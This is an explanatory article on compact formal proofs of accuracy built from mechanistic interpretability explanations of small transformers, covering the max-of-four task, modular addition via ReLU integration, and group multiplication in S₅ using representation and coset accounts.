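# Scaling rigorous mechanistic explanations from small algorithmic networks to frontier models

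## What a proof about a trained network consists of

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out what algorithm it carries out. Most of the resulting mechanistic explanations rest on experiments and the researchers' judgement. Since 2024, a small group of researchers has turned explanations of a few very small networks into mathematical proofs that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. These networks find the largest of several numbers, add numbers as on a clock face, or combine the elements of a mathematical group. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, are many orders of magnitude larger, and whether anyone can write such proofs for them is an open question.

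A proof about a trained network covers every input in a stated domain, not just the inputs tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that formally verified proofs could help make powerful AI systems safe and reliable. They argue that proofs about large models will have to be compact, meaning that checking them takes much less computation than running the network on every input.

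### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are fixed once training ends. Its intermediate results, the activations, depend on the input, and anyone who has the weights can compute all of them. The network is still hard to understand because it contains a great many numbers and nothing indicates what each one represents.

The transformer is the design behind today's language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and can be whole numbers in a toy task. It outputs a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the answer. The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each input token in a table called the embedding, then adds another vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then has its own running vector, called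 the residual stream, and every later layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it.

Two sorts of layer do the work. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position it computes how well that position matches itself and each earlier one, turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1 (a step known as softmax), and adds to the stream a weighted average of what those positions hold. One such calculation is an attention head, and a layer can have several. The nonlinear layer, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), treats each position by itself: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a bent function, such as one that replaces negatives with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write block number k of a transformer as two additions, with H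 for the residual stream:

H′ₖ = Hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Hₖ₋₁)

Hₖ = H′ₖ + MLPₖ(H′ₖ)

After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into output scores. A one-layer transformer has one block, and large models have many.

The network that Gross and colleagues study is simpler still. It has one attention head, no nonlinear layer and 8,320 weights. Its vocabulary is the whole numbers from 0 to 63, and its vectors have length 32. Its task is to output the largest of four input numbers, each a single token. Because the layers only add to the stream, the output scores are the sum of a contribution that passes through the attention head and one that runs straight from the embedding to the output, and a person can study the two separately.

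MLPs in larger models are hard to read this way because each neuron responds to unrelated inputs. Researchers therefore often train a sparse replacement network whose units, called features, each correspond to one recognisable property of the input. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream at one layer, transcoders imitate an MLP, and crosscoders reconstruct several layers at once. All of them are approximations, so a proof that relies on one has to account for the difference between the replacement and the original model.

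### From a suggestive circuit to a proof

An explanation usually begins as a circuit, a set of parts of the network that together seem to perform the task. Gross and colleagues saw two patterns in one network's weights. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, and it copies whatever it attends to into the output. Together these would produce the maximum. But a pattern that stands out in a plot of a matrix may not drive the output, and a small entry elsewhere may matter more than it appears to.

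A causal test addresses part of that worry. The researcher changes a component of the network and watches the output. If the explanation above is right, attention depends on the sizes of the numbers and not on their order, so the network should not need the component of the attention calculation that depends on position. Gross and colleagues set that component to zero in all 151 networks they had trained on the task, and average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This is good evidence that the networks do not need the component. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the explanation, because an intervention tests only the component it changes, and only with the replacement value the experimenter chose.

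A network this small can also be checked on every possible input. Four numbers with 64 possible values each make 64⁴, or 16,777,216, sequences, and a computer can run them all. Most of these are new to the network, which was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total. The check gives the network's exact accuracy, but it doesn't test the explanation, because the count of correct answers would be the same if the account of attending and copying were false. The method also becomes impractical for longer sequences. Each additional number multiplies the work by at least 64, and for sequences of twenty numbers Gross and colleagues estimate that the check would take about 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations, some 2⁷⁰ times what it took to train the language model GPT-3.

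A proof based on a mechanistic explanation uses the claimed mechanism to establish a guarantee about all inputs without running the network on most of them. The guarantee is weaker where the claimed mechanism differs from what the network does.

### The theorem, and the two parts of its proof

Gross and colleagues give every theorem the same form:

s = E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

M is the trained network, t is an input and l is its correct label. The function f scores the network's output against the label. E is the average over a probability distribution D of inputs and labels, so s is the network's true average score, and b is the number the proof supplies. When the task is to find the largest number in a sequence, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D gives each of the 64⁴ sequences the same probability. The theorem is then that the network's accuracy is at least b.

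Any property with a formal definition can serve as f, which excludes properties that nobody can define formally, such as honesty in conversation. For D, no one can list every text that a language model might be given, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which applies the approach to a small model of English stories, aims to bound the model's loss (its prediction error, where lower is better) over the training dataset. That bound would not apply to other text. In the toy task, D already covers all valid inputs. The proofs there also bound accuracy on separate pieces of the domain, so, as Gross and colleagues point out, they yield a bound for any other distribution over the same sequences, including one that an adversary picks.

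The proof relies on a program, C, which takes a network's weights as input and returns a number. A mathematical argument, Q, shows that for every network M′ of the given architecture, whatever its weights, C(M′) is at most the true average score of M′. Running C on the actual network gives b. The complete proof is Q together with a trace, a step-by-step record of that run.

Q is ordinary mathematics that people write once. It does not grow with the network, and it is much shorter than the list of weights, which is itself shorter than the trace. Gross and colleagues therefore take the length of the proof to be the length of the trace, which is in effect the amount of computation needed to run C. They express it as a count of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and as a formula for how that amount grows with the vocabulary, the sequence length and the size of the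 vectors. Their treatment leaves one gap, because Q is about exact real numbers, while a computer runs C and the network in rounded arithmetic. They think existing methods could bound the rounding error and leave that to future work.

### Finding a proof and checking it

The compute needed to run C doesn't include the work of designing it. A researcher may spend months on a network before understanding what it does, and none of that time counts towards the length of the proof. Similarly, finding the prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but checking them by multiplication is easy.

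For example, some of the proofs for the largest-number task use a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple pieces ordered by size. Computing one takes many steps, but Gross and colleagues count only the steps needed to verify the answer, which means confirming that the pieces have the required form and multiply back to the original matrix. Some proofs also need a well-chosen "gap", a number that fixes how far below the maximum the other numbers must lie before C may treat them as a group. The slides of a talk by Gross, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), describe a slow search for good gaps. C only has to use the gaps that the search finds.

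This is safe because Q holds for any gap, so a bad choice gives a lower b that is still true. A bad explanation also gives a lower but still true b. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a survey of ways to judge interpretability work, writes the program as V(θ, E), which takes the weights θ and the explanation E as separate inputs and returns a worst-case bound. Nobody has to trust E or the person or machine that proposed it. The Topos Institute slides give this as one reason for interest in the method, since a future AI system might produce explanations faster than people could vet them.

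### Brute force, the empty proof and the line between them

Two proofs can be written for any network without understanding it. In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on every input, counts the correct answers and divides by the number of inputs. The program is a few lines of code, and Q is trivial because the number C returns is by definition the accuracy. The bound is exact, but this proof takes the most computation of any available, about 2⁴⁷ operations for the four-number task by the estimate of Gross and colleagues. In the empty proof, C ignores the weights and returns 0. This takes almost no computation, and Q is trivial because accuracy cannot be below 0%.

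Between these extremes lies a family of proofs that need no insight either. Run the network on a tenth of the inputs and count all the others as failures. The cost falls to a tenth, and so, roughly, does the bound: a network that is always right gets a guarantee of 10%. Half the inputs give 50%. On a graph with cost along the bottom and the bound up the side, these proofs form a straight line from the empty proof to brute force, and the Topos Institute slides draw it as the baseline. (A random tenth of the inputs would in fact reveal the accuracy very closely, but with some chance of error, so the result would be an estimate and not a proof.)

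An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof above that line. For example, one of the proofs for the four-number task guarantees about 95% accuracy using about 2²⁵ operations, while the straight line reaches only about 0.00002% with the same number of operations.

To compare bounds across networks, Gross and colleagues divide the bound by the true score, b/s, and call the result tightness. Brute force has a tightness of 1. A bound of 95% on a network that is right 99.9% of the time has a tightness of about 0.95. Bounds with a tightness near 0 are vacuous, meaning they are true but useless. The empty proof gives a vacuous bound of 0%, but a long and careful computation can also produce a vacuous bound. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and some gave bounds of about 0.0003% for networks that almost never make a mistake.

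### Assuming the worst about what is unexplained

No explanation accounts for a trained network completely, so C has to allow for the unexplained remainder, called the residual term. In ordinary interpretability experiments, researchers ablate the remainder, which means overwriting it with something neutral, such as zero or its average value, and check whether the network still works. This can't guarantee performance, because on some input the real remainder may do more harm than the neutral value does. A proof has to assume that the remainder takes the worst possible value within limits that C can establish from the weights. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

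An invented example with four inputs shows the effect. The lead is the score of the right answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer, so the network is correct when the lead is above zero. Suppose C can compute the explained part of the lead exactly and establish that the remainder shifts the lead by at most 1.0 in either direction.

| Input | Lead from the explained part | What the remainder really adds | True lead | Lead in the worst case |
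|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | +0.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The network gets all four right, and it still does with the remainder set to zero. In the worst case only three are right, so the proof guarantees 75%, and its tightness is 0.75. If C could show only that the remainder stays below 4.0, every entry in the last column would be negative and the bound would be 0%, even though the network and its real remainder would be unchanged. Tighter limits on the remainder generally take more computation, and most of the computation needed for a tight bound goes into those limits.

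In the example, C still handled each input in turn, but compact proofs save work by using one calculation to cover many inputs. Gross and colleagues replace the real inputs with a smaller set of artificial "relaxed" inputs, each at least as hard for the network as any real input it represents. If the network gets a relaxed input right, it also gets right all the real inputs that it represents. Otherwise, the proof counts all of those real inputs as wrong, including any the network gets right.

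A relaxation can easily allow too many impossible cases to give a useful bound. Attention produces a weighted average, which is most extreme when all the weight falls on a single item, so the simplest safe assumption is that an attention head might put all its weight on the most damaging token. For a network that finds the largest number, this allows the head to ignore that number altogether, and Gross and colleagues note that the resulting bound is a useless 0%. They had to describe a narrower set of attention weights that still contains every pattern the network can produce, excludes most of the impossible ones, and has worst cases that C can find with little computation. This is harder in networks with several unexplained parts in sequence, because each worst case feeds into the next.

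## Modular addition and the problem of the nonlinear layer

The network that finds the largest of four numbers has no nonlinear layer, which makes short proofs about it much easier to write. A proof can multiply several of its weight matrices together once and reuse the product for every input, but it can't do this across a nonlinear layer. Most of the nonlinear layers in this section use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Which neurons output zero depends on the input, so the layer acts as a different matrix on different inputs, and the obvious way to find out what it does is to run it on every input.

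In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use a count of parameters to show why nonlinear layers are hard to compress. A stack of k linear layers, each an m × m matrix, is equivalent to a single matrix of m² numbers, but with ReLUs between the layers, all km² numbers can matter. Every block of a large language model contains a nonlinear layer, so proofs about such models need some way to compress these layers. Yip and colleagues tried to do this for a small, much-studied transformer that relies on its ReLU layer to perform modular addition.

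### The task and its early explanations

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2. Yip and colleagues use the prime p = 59, so there are 59 possible answers and 59² = 3,481 possible inputs.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo p and found that it places numbers on circles. The number a becomes the point (cos ka, sin ka), where k = 2πj/p and the frequency j is a whole number, so counting from 0 to p − 1 goes around the circle j times. A trained network uses a handful of frequencies, each with its own circle. Nanda and colleagues found that when the network adds a and b, its score for a candidate answer c follows the sum of cos(k(a + b − c)) over those frequencies.

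Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in the same year that networks can reach such scores in two ways, which they named the "clock" and the "pizza". A clock network multiplies the coordinates of the two points, which adds their angles and gives a point on the circle at angle k(a + b). A pizza network only averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle:

½(cos ka + cos kb, sin ka + sin kb) = cos(k(a−b)/2) · (cos(k(a+b)/2), sin(k(a+b)/2))

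The averaged point lies along the halfway angle k(a+b)/2, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b. Scoring the answers requires the full angle k(a+b), so the nonlinear layer has to double the halfway angle.

Neither team explained how the layer performs its computation. According to Yip and colleagues, Nanda's team described the layer's inputs and outputs but treated the layer as a black box, while Zhong's team confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every input. Zhong's approach is a brute-force proof about one layer.

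### A sum of neurons as an area

Yip and colleagues studied one-layer pizza transformers with 512 ReLU neurons. They fixed the attention so that it always takes half of each number's vector, which leaves the ReLU as the only nonlinear step. They trained on 80% of the input pairs, and the finished networks get all 3,481 right. The score for an answer c is then approximately a sum over the 512 neurons, in which each neuron contributes its activation times the weight that connects it to c. (A part of the score also bypasses the neurons, but it is small.)

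In the network they examined most closely, four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22) account for nearly all of the computation. Almost every neuron belongs to a single frequency, which for most neurons explains more than 96% of the variation in their input. Each neuron also has a phase φ, the angle on the circle to which it responds most strongly, and the neurons of each frequency have phases all around the circle. The weights from a neuron to the 59 outputs also form a cosine wave, with a phase of almost exactly 2φ.

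Up to a scaling factor, a neuron with phase φ therefore receives

½[cos(ka − φ) + cos(kb − φ)] = cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(φ − k(a+b)/2)

and adds the ReLU of this number, multiplied by cos(2φ − kc), to the score for c. If a great many neurons had phases spread evenly around the circle, their sum would approach an integral over φ, and that integral has an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a−b)/2) cos(φ − k(a+b)/2)] cos(2φ − kc) dφ = (2/3) |cos(k(a−b)/2)| cos(k(a+b−c))

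where φ runs from −π to π.

Let v = cos(k(a−b)/2), which does not depend on φ. If v is positive, it factors out of the ReLU. If v is negative, the ReLU keeps the opposite half of the circle, but shifting φ by half a turn shifts 2φ − kc by a full turn, so cos(2φ − kc) is unchanged. The factor is |v| in both cases.

Next, measure the phase from the halfway angle by setting θ = φ − k(a+b)/2. The output wave becomes cos(2θ + k(a+b−c)), which expands to

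cos(2θ) cos(k(a+b−c)) − sin(2θ) sin(k(a+b−c)).

ReLU[cos θ] has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin(2θ) changes sign, so the second term integrates to zero over the circle. This leaves |v| cos(k(a+b−c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, where cos θ is positive, and that integral is 2/3.

Yip and colleagues factor out |v| and use the opposite sign for the phase, writing the identity as ∫ ReLU[±cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c)). Replacing φ by −φ turns one form into the other.

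A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under this curve with a row of rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and the width comes from the size of the neuron's weights.

### Why the right answer wins

The result contains cos(k(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a + b modulo p, because p is prime. With one frequency, however, the margin is tiny. Some wrong answer is always one step from the right one on the circle, and with p = 59 its cosine is 0.994. The network needs several frequencies because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. If the four frequencies above had equal weight, the best wrong answer would score about 1.9 out of a possible 4.

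Another reason is that the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)| is nearly zero for some pairs (a, b) at a given frequency, so that frequency gives almost no information for those pairs. For a = 30 and b = 3, the factor is 0.03 at frequency 12, but 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98 at the other three.

The trained network also reduces this weakness in a way the simple account misses. Yip and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained 86% of the variation in the network's scores. The clock formula, which lacks the factor that causes the weakness, explained 98%, even though this was supposed to be a pizza network. They traced the discrepancy to a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency and with a phase of about 2φ + π. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a−b)) cos(k(a+b−c)). Where the main factor is near zero, cos(k(a−b)) is near −1, so the extra term favours the right answer.

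### Bounding the error without running the layer

A proof has to bound how far the rectangles' total area can be from the true area. Yip and colleagues get this bound from the slope of the curve, which is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. A rectangle takes its height from the curve at one phase, so at a distance x from that phase the curve and the top of the rectangle differ by at most 2x. Integrating this difference across the rectangle's width bounds the error of one neuron, which is at most w²/2 for a rectangle of width w centred on its phase. Adding up the bounds for all the neurons bounds the error of the layer.

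This calculation needs only the phase and weight of each neuron, and its result holds for all values of a, b and c. The layer's two matrices hold about 131,000 weights (2 × 512 × 128). Running the layer on all 3,481 inputs takes about 456 million multiplications, whereas the target for this proof is a number of steps comparable to reading each weight once. Yip and colleagues regard that as the minimum for any proof, since every weight has to be read.

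The bounds include an allowance for output phases that are not exactly 2φ. They cover only the |x|/2 half of ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2, because the x/2 half contributes nothing to the integral and, since it is linear, can be compressed separately.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error, from running every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bound on the relative error, from the weights | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

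The errors are fractions of the integral's average size. Guessing zero for the integral requires no knowledge of the layer and gives a relative error of 1, so Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous. All four bounds are below 1, but they are ten to sixteen times larger than the actual errors.

A non-vacuous bound here establishes less than a non-vacuous bound on accuracy. The bounds limit how far one layer departs from a formula, but they do not establish that the network gives right answers, and errors of the size they allow could change the answer. If the four frequencies have equal weight and a equals b, the right answer leads the best wrong one by about 2.1 times the peak height of a single frequency's wave, while the four bounds together allow errors to shift that lead by about 2.8 times that height. Yip and colleagues also say that a complete bound would have to include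 several terms they neglected, among them the layer's bias (a constant added to each neuron's input) and the part of the score that bypasses the neurons. They left this and a short description of the whole network to future work.

The account holds for many networks of this kind, though not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and in 100 of them every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. They calculated the errors for those 100, which gave 358 combinations of network and frequency. In 295 of these, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and almost all the bounds were better than guessing zero. The method therefore works where the mechanism is present, but the calculations left out a third of the networks because the mechanism was less clean in them.

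### Why the errors cancel

The gap between 0.05 and 0.70 arises because some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it. These errors cancel in the real network, but the proof adds up their sizes. At frequency 12 the phases lie 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons. If the phases were evenly spaced and the neurons had equal weights, the slope argument would limit the rectangles' relative error to about 0.2. For the real layout it gives 0.54, and the mismatched output phases add the remaining 0.16.

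The phases are spaced very unevenly. The standard deviation of the gaps between them is 0.049, nearly as large as the mean gap, which is about what random placement would produce. But 116 phases placed at random with equal weights would typically give an error of about a quarter, while the network's error is a twentieth. Either the weights make up for the uneven spacing or the phases balance over longer stretches of the circle. Yip and colleagues suspect that regions where the rectangles are too dense partly offset neighbouring regions where they are too sparse, but do not know how to compute this effect efficiently.

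Jason Gross, who worked on this study and the largest-number proofs, discussed the gap with the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. He said researchers know which points the network picks but not why those points approximate the integral so well. In his experience, whenever he had trouble shortening a proof, there was something about the network he had not understood. On that view, the slack in the bound shows where the explanation is incomplete.

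He, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing explanation in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a plain two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons on modular addition with p = 23. It had the same doubled phases, which were spread almost uniformly within each frequency. To measure the balance, they averaged the cosines and sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ over the neurons of a frequency. All the averages were close to zero, even though the individual phases were not evenly spaced.

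He and colleagues then prove that this kind of balance is enough for a simpler activation function that squares its input. With squaring, a neuron's contribution to the score for answer c splits into the wanted wave, cos(k(a+b−c)), and two unwanted waves, one containing 2φ and the other 4φ. If the cosines and sines of 2φ and 4φ sum to exactly zero within each frequency, both unwanted waves vanish, and a finite number of neurons gives the same answer as the integral. They show that the total then has a peak at the right answer and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b.

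This suggests a way to bound the error with less computation, because a program can compute such sums in one pass over the neurons. It doesn't yet give a proof for the networks that Yip and colleagues studied. The ReLU produces infinitely many waves, in 6φ, 8φ and so on, and a proof would have to bound them all. The theorem also assumes that every possible frequency has the same number of neurons. That is roughly true of He and colleagues' network, which used all 11 frequencies, but most of the networks with p = 59 used three to five of the 29 possible.

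*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyzes the ReLU itself in a network whose weights are exact cosine waves. Each neuron has one random phase for a and another for b, and its output phase is their sum. The doubled phase is the special case in which the two are equal. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1, because each neuron's contribution is bounded and independent of the others, so the random errors average out. This is good support for the idea that the sum approximates an integral. But the result concerns randomly built networks in the limit of infinite width, and a proof about a trained network has to deal with the particular phases that training produced.

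### One pizza or two algorithms

The integration account was built for pizza networks, so it matters how common they are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They prove that if each neuron responds to a plain sum of one wave in a and one in b, the neurons that share a frequency can represent the inputs in only two ways. The representation is a flat disc (the pizza) when the two phases are always equal, or a torus (the surface of a ring) when the phases are independent.

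They tested this on networks that Zhong's team had published. In both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the input to one frequency's neurons, and the points formed the same disc. A torus appeared only in networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

Yip and colleagues found clock-like scores in a pizza network, which fits this picture because it shows that a network's scores are a poor guide to its mechanism. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the integration account may also apply to transformers with ordinary attention, although Yip and colleagues computed their bounds only for fixed attention.

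*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the frequencies work together. A neuron is active only on a set of numbers spaced almost regularly around the clock face, called an approximate coset. Each frequency therefore narrows the answer to a few regions, and several frequencies together single it out. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders on division by several suitable divisors determine the number. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues summarise the work as showing that networks of several designs converge on this scheme, and that the number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of p. The integral explains a separate step, which is how the nonlinear layer handles each frequency.

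### Symmetry as a source of short proofs

The integral makes a short proof possible because of a symmetry in the network. Adding 1 to both a and b moves the halfway angle by k, so the neuron at phase φ + k now has the activation that the neuron at φ had before. Its weight to output c + 2 equals the weight from the neuron at φ to output c. The new score for c + 2 is therefore the old score for c, with the neurons summed in a different order, so a proof for one pair covers every pair with the same difference a − b. In a real network, the neurons are not spread perfectly evenly, so the match is approximate and the error becomes part of the residual term.

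Yip and colleagues show that, for the ReLU and a wide class of other functions, the score for c is cos(k(a+b−c)) times a quantity that doesn't depend on c. Gross told Filan that once a proof has used the symmetry, it only has to show that this quantity is positive.

He and colleagues ran an experiment that supports this. They replaced the ReLU in their trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth and eighth powers, and the exponential. It fell to about 4%, chance level for 23 answers, with the identity function and the cube, for which the quantity is zero.

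Filan objected that such tasks are bound to be symmetrical, because modular addition forms a mathematical group and groups describe symmetry, whereas language doesn't look symmetrical at all. Gross answered that the symmetry in modular addition consists of two simpler properties that he would expect to find in language as well. Some differences between inputs don't affect the output, and a network processes many different inputs in the same way. A proof could treat such inputs, for example synonyms or two capitalisations of the same word, as a single case. Gross also argued more generally that any network that handles new inputs well must process them much like inputs it has seen.

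This is a reasonable expectation, but at the time of the interview Gross had no proof about a language model to support it. Synonyms are interchangeable in most sentences but not all, so every merged pair would leave a residual term to bound. The savings might also be small. Merging texts in pairs halves the length of a brute-force proof at best, while the symmetry in modular addition merges 59 input pairs at a time, and the proof doesn't have to run the layer on any of them. Gross guessed that a bound would survive merging texts that differ only in capitalisation, but that most existing explanations more complicated than "the network treats these cases the same" would ruin it.

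Yip and colleagues say their method for nonlinear layers needs neurons that can be ordered along a line or circle, as the phases order them here. Each neuron's weight must match its distance from its neighbours, and neighbouring neurons must behave almost identically on every input. A researcher must also find a formula for the resulting integral. Yip and colleagues think some steps could carry over to layers without such a formula, but they describe the work as highly labour-intensive and say it would need automated tools to be practical.

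## Group multiplication and other small networks with checked explanations

The hours on a clock face form a finite group under addition. A finite group is a finite set with a rule that combines any two elements x and y into an element of the set, written xy. The rule must be associative, meaning that (xy)z always equals x(yz). The set must contain an identity, which leaves every element it combines with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. On a twelve-hour clock, the identity is 0 and the inverse of 3 is 9.

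Permutations, the ways of rearranging a row of objects, also form a group, and the order in which they are combined matters. Swapping the first two places of the row ABC gives BAC, and then swapping the last two places gives BCA. The same swaps in the opposite order give ACB and then CAB. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form the group S₅.

In the group-multiplication task, a network receives two elements of a group and must output their product. The group S₅ has 14,400 possible pairs, and a computer can run them all in about two seconds, so nobody needs a short proof to measure a network's accuracy. The task is useful for testing explanations. Two teams studied the same kind of network and disagreed about how it works, and a third team then tried to turn their explanations into proofs.

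### Two accounts of the same networks

The networks have a single hidden layer, with 128 ReLU neurons in the S₅ studies. Once consecutive matrices are multiplied together, each neuron i has one weight for every possible left input, one for every right input and one for every answer. The score of answer z is then

score(z) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)]

where c(z) is a constant, or bias, for each answer. For S₅ this formula contains 46,200 numbers (3 × 128 × 120 weights and 120 biases).

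*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the networks through representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). For clock addition the matrices are rotations, and each frequency from the previous section is a different representation. S₅ has seven representations that cannot be split into smaller ones. The one that networks trained on S₅ use most, the standard representation, consists of 4 × 4 matrices.

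On this account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them in the ReLU layer, and scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). The trace is largest when ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹) is the identity matrix, and for the standard representation this is true only when z = xy.

Chughtai and colleagues found that the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores. When they kept only that part of the scores, the loss fell by 70%. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(xy) in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But that part made up only 11% of the variation in the neurons concerned, and the researchers did not work out how ReLUs could multiply matrices.

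Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that a typical neuron's weights take nearly the same value on every element of a coset of a subgroup. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in S₅ that leave the object in place 5 where it is. Its cosets are shifted copies of it, here the sets of permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1, to place 2 and so on.

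One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The permutation y acts first and moves that object to some place k. Then x fills place 1 with the object from some place m. So xy moves the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when k = m. The neuron's left weight is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for m = 1 to 5, and its right weight is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for k = 1 to 5. Their sum is 2(k − m), which is zero only when k = m.

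The ReLU discards negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover the cases where k is less than m. When either neuron is active, the output weights lower the scores of all answers that move the object from place 5 to place 1, relative to the other answers. The network has such neurons for each of the 25 pairs of places, so every wrong answer has its score lowered for at least one pair, while the right answer never does.

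Stander and colleagues found some degree of this pattern in more than 99% of the neurons of 228 networks, and in most of those neurons it was almost exact. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for a one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation is odd or even. They also showed that the scores would resemble traces anyway, because the number of cosets that xy and z share rises and falls with the trace.

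They then tested their account's predictions by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of the left weights alone reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs of both the left and right weights kept it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, a result Stander and colleagues thought the representation account could not explain.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so its networks can't be using cosets. All the results still went in the same direction as before; with the absolute value, for example, the loss fell from 0.071 to 0.0045. The earlier results were therefore little evidence for the coset account, although different results could have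 refuted it.

### The structure that both accounts missed

Wu and colleagues found a more specific pattern in the weights. The standard representation of S₅ has five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, one for each place in the row, and every matrix ρ(x) just shuffles them. The version for S₄, the group of permutations of four objects, is easier to picture because its four arrows point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Wu and colleagues recovered this tetrahedron directly from a network's weights. They call such a collection of arrows a ρ-set.

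Each neuron corresponds to a pair of arrows, b and b′, and all the neurons for one set of arrows share a further vector, a. Up to scaling, the weights are

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

Each of the five places has a number, the dot product of the vector a with that place's arrow. If b is the arrow for place 1 and b′ the arrow for place 5, the neuron subtracts the number for place k from the number for place m. This is the coset comparison from the example above, where the numbers happened to be evenly spaced. Wu and colleagues add that all 25 pairs use the same five numbers and that the same arrows determine the output weights.

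These two facts make the whole network symmetrical. Since the matrices only shuffle the arrows, the sum over all pairs can be reordered so that x and y drop out of the ReLU:

score(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] · ReLU[a · (b − b′)]

where the sum runs over all pairs b, b′. The score depends only on g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Every input pair therefore produces the same 120 scores in a different order, and checking one pair settles all 14,400. In modular addition, the corresponding symmetry covered only 59 pairs at a time.

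The formula also shows why the right answer scores highest. The quantity b · ρ(g)b′ has one value when g moves b′ to b and a lower value otherwise. So, apart from a constant, an answer's score is minus the total amount by which g moves arrows to places with higher numbers. The identity moves nothing, so its penalty is zero. If the five numbers differ, any other permutation must move at least one arrow to a higher number, because the increases and decreases cancel across the five places.

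The two earlier accounts both describe real features of single neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that a weight function has the arrow structure exactly when it fits both the representation description and the coset description. The arrows also explain a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of arrows for the standard representation has 5 members, so it needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the other representation has 10 members and needs 100 neurons.

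### From the explanation to an accuracy bound

To turn this account into a proof, Wu and colleagues construct an idealised network that follows it exactly. In the account, each neuron has a representation, a pair of arrows and a shared vector. Before building the network from these parts, the program checks that the matrices shuffle the arrows, that the shared vector is the same throughout a circuit, and that every pair of arrows has equal weight.

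The program runs this network on a single input pair and records the margin M by which the right answer leads. By symmetry, M is the same for every pair. For each pair, the program also computes an upper bound L on how far the real network's margin could fall below M. The proved accuracy is the share of the 14,400 pairs for which M is greater than L.

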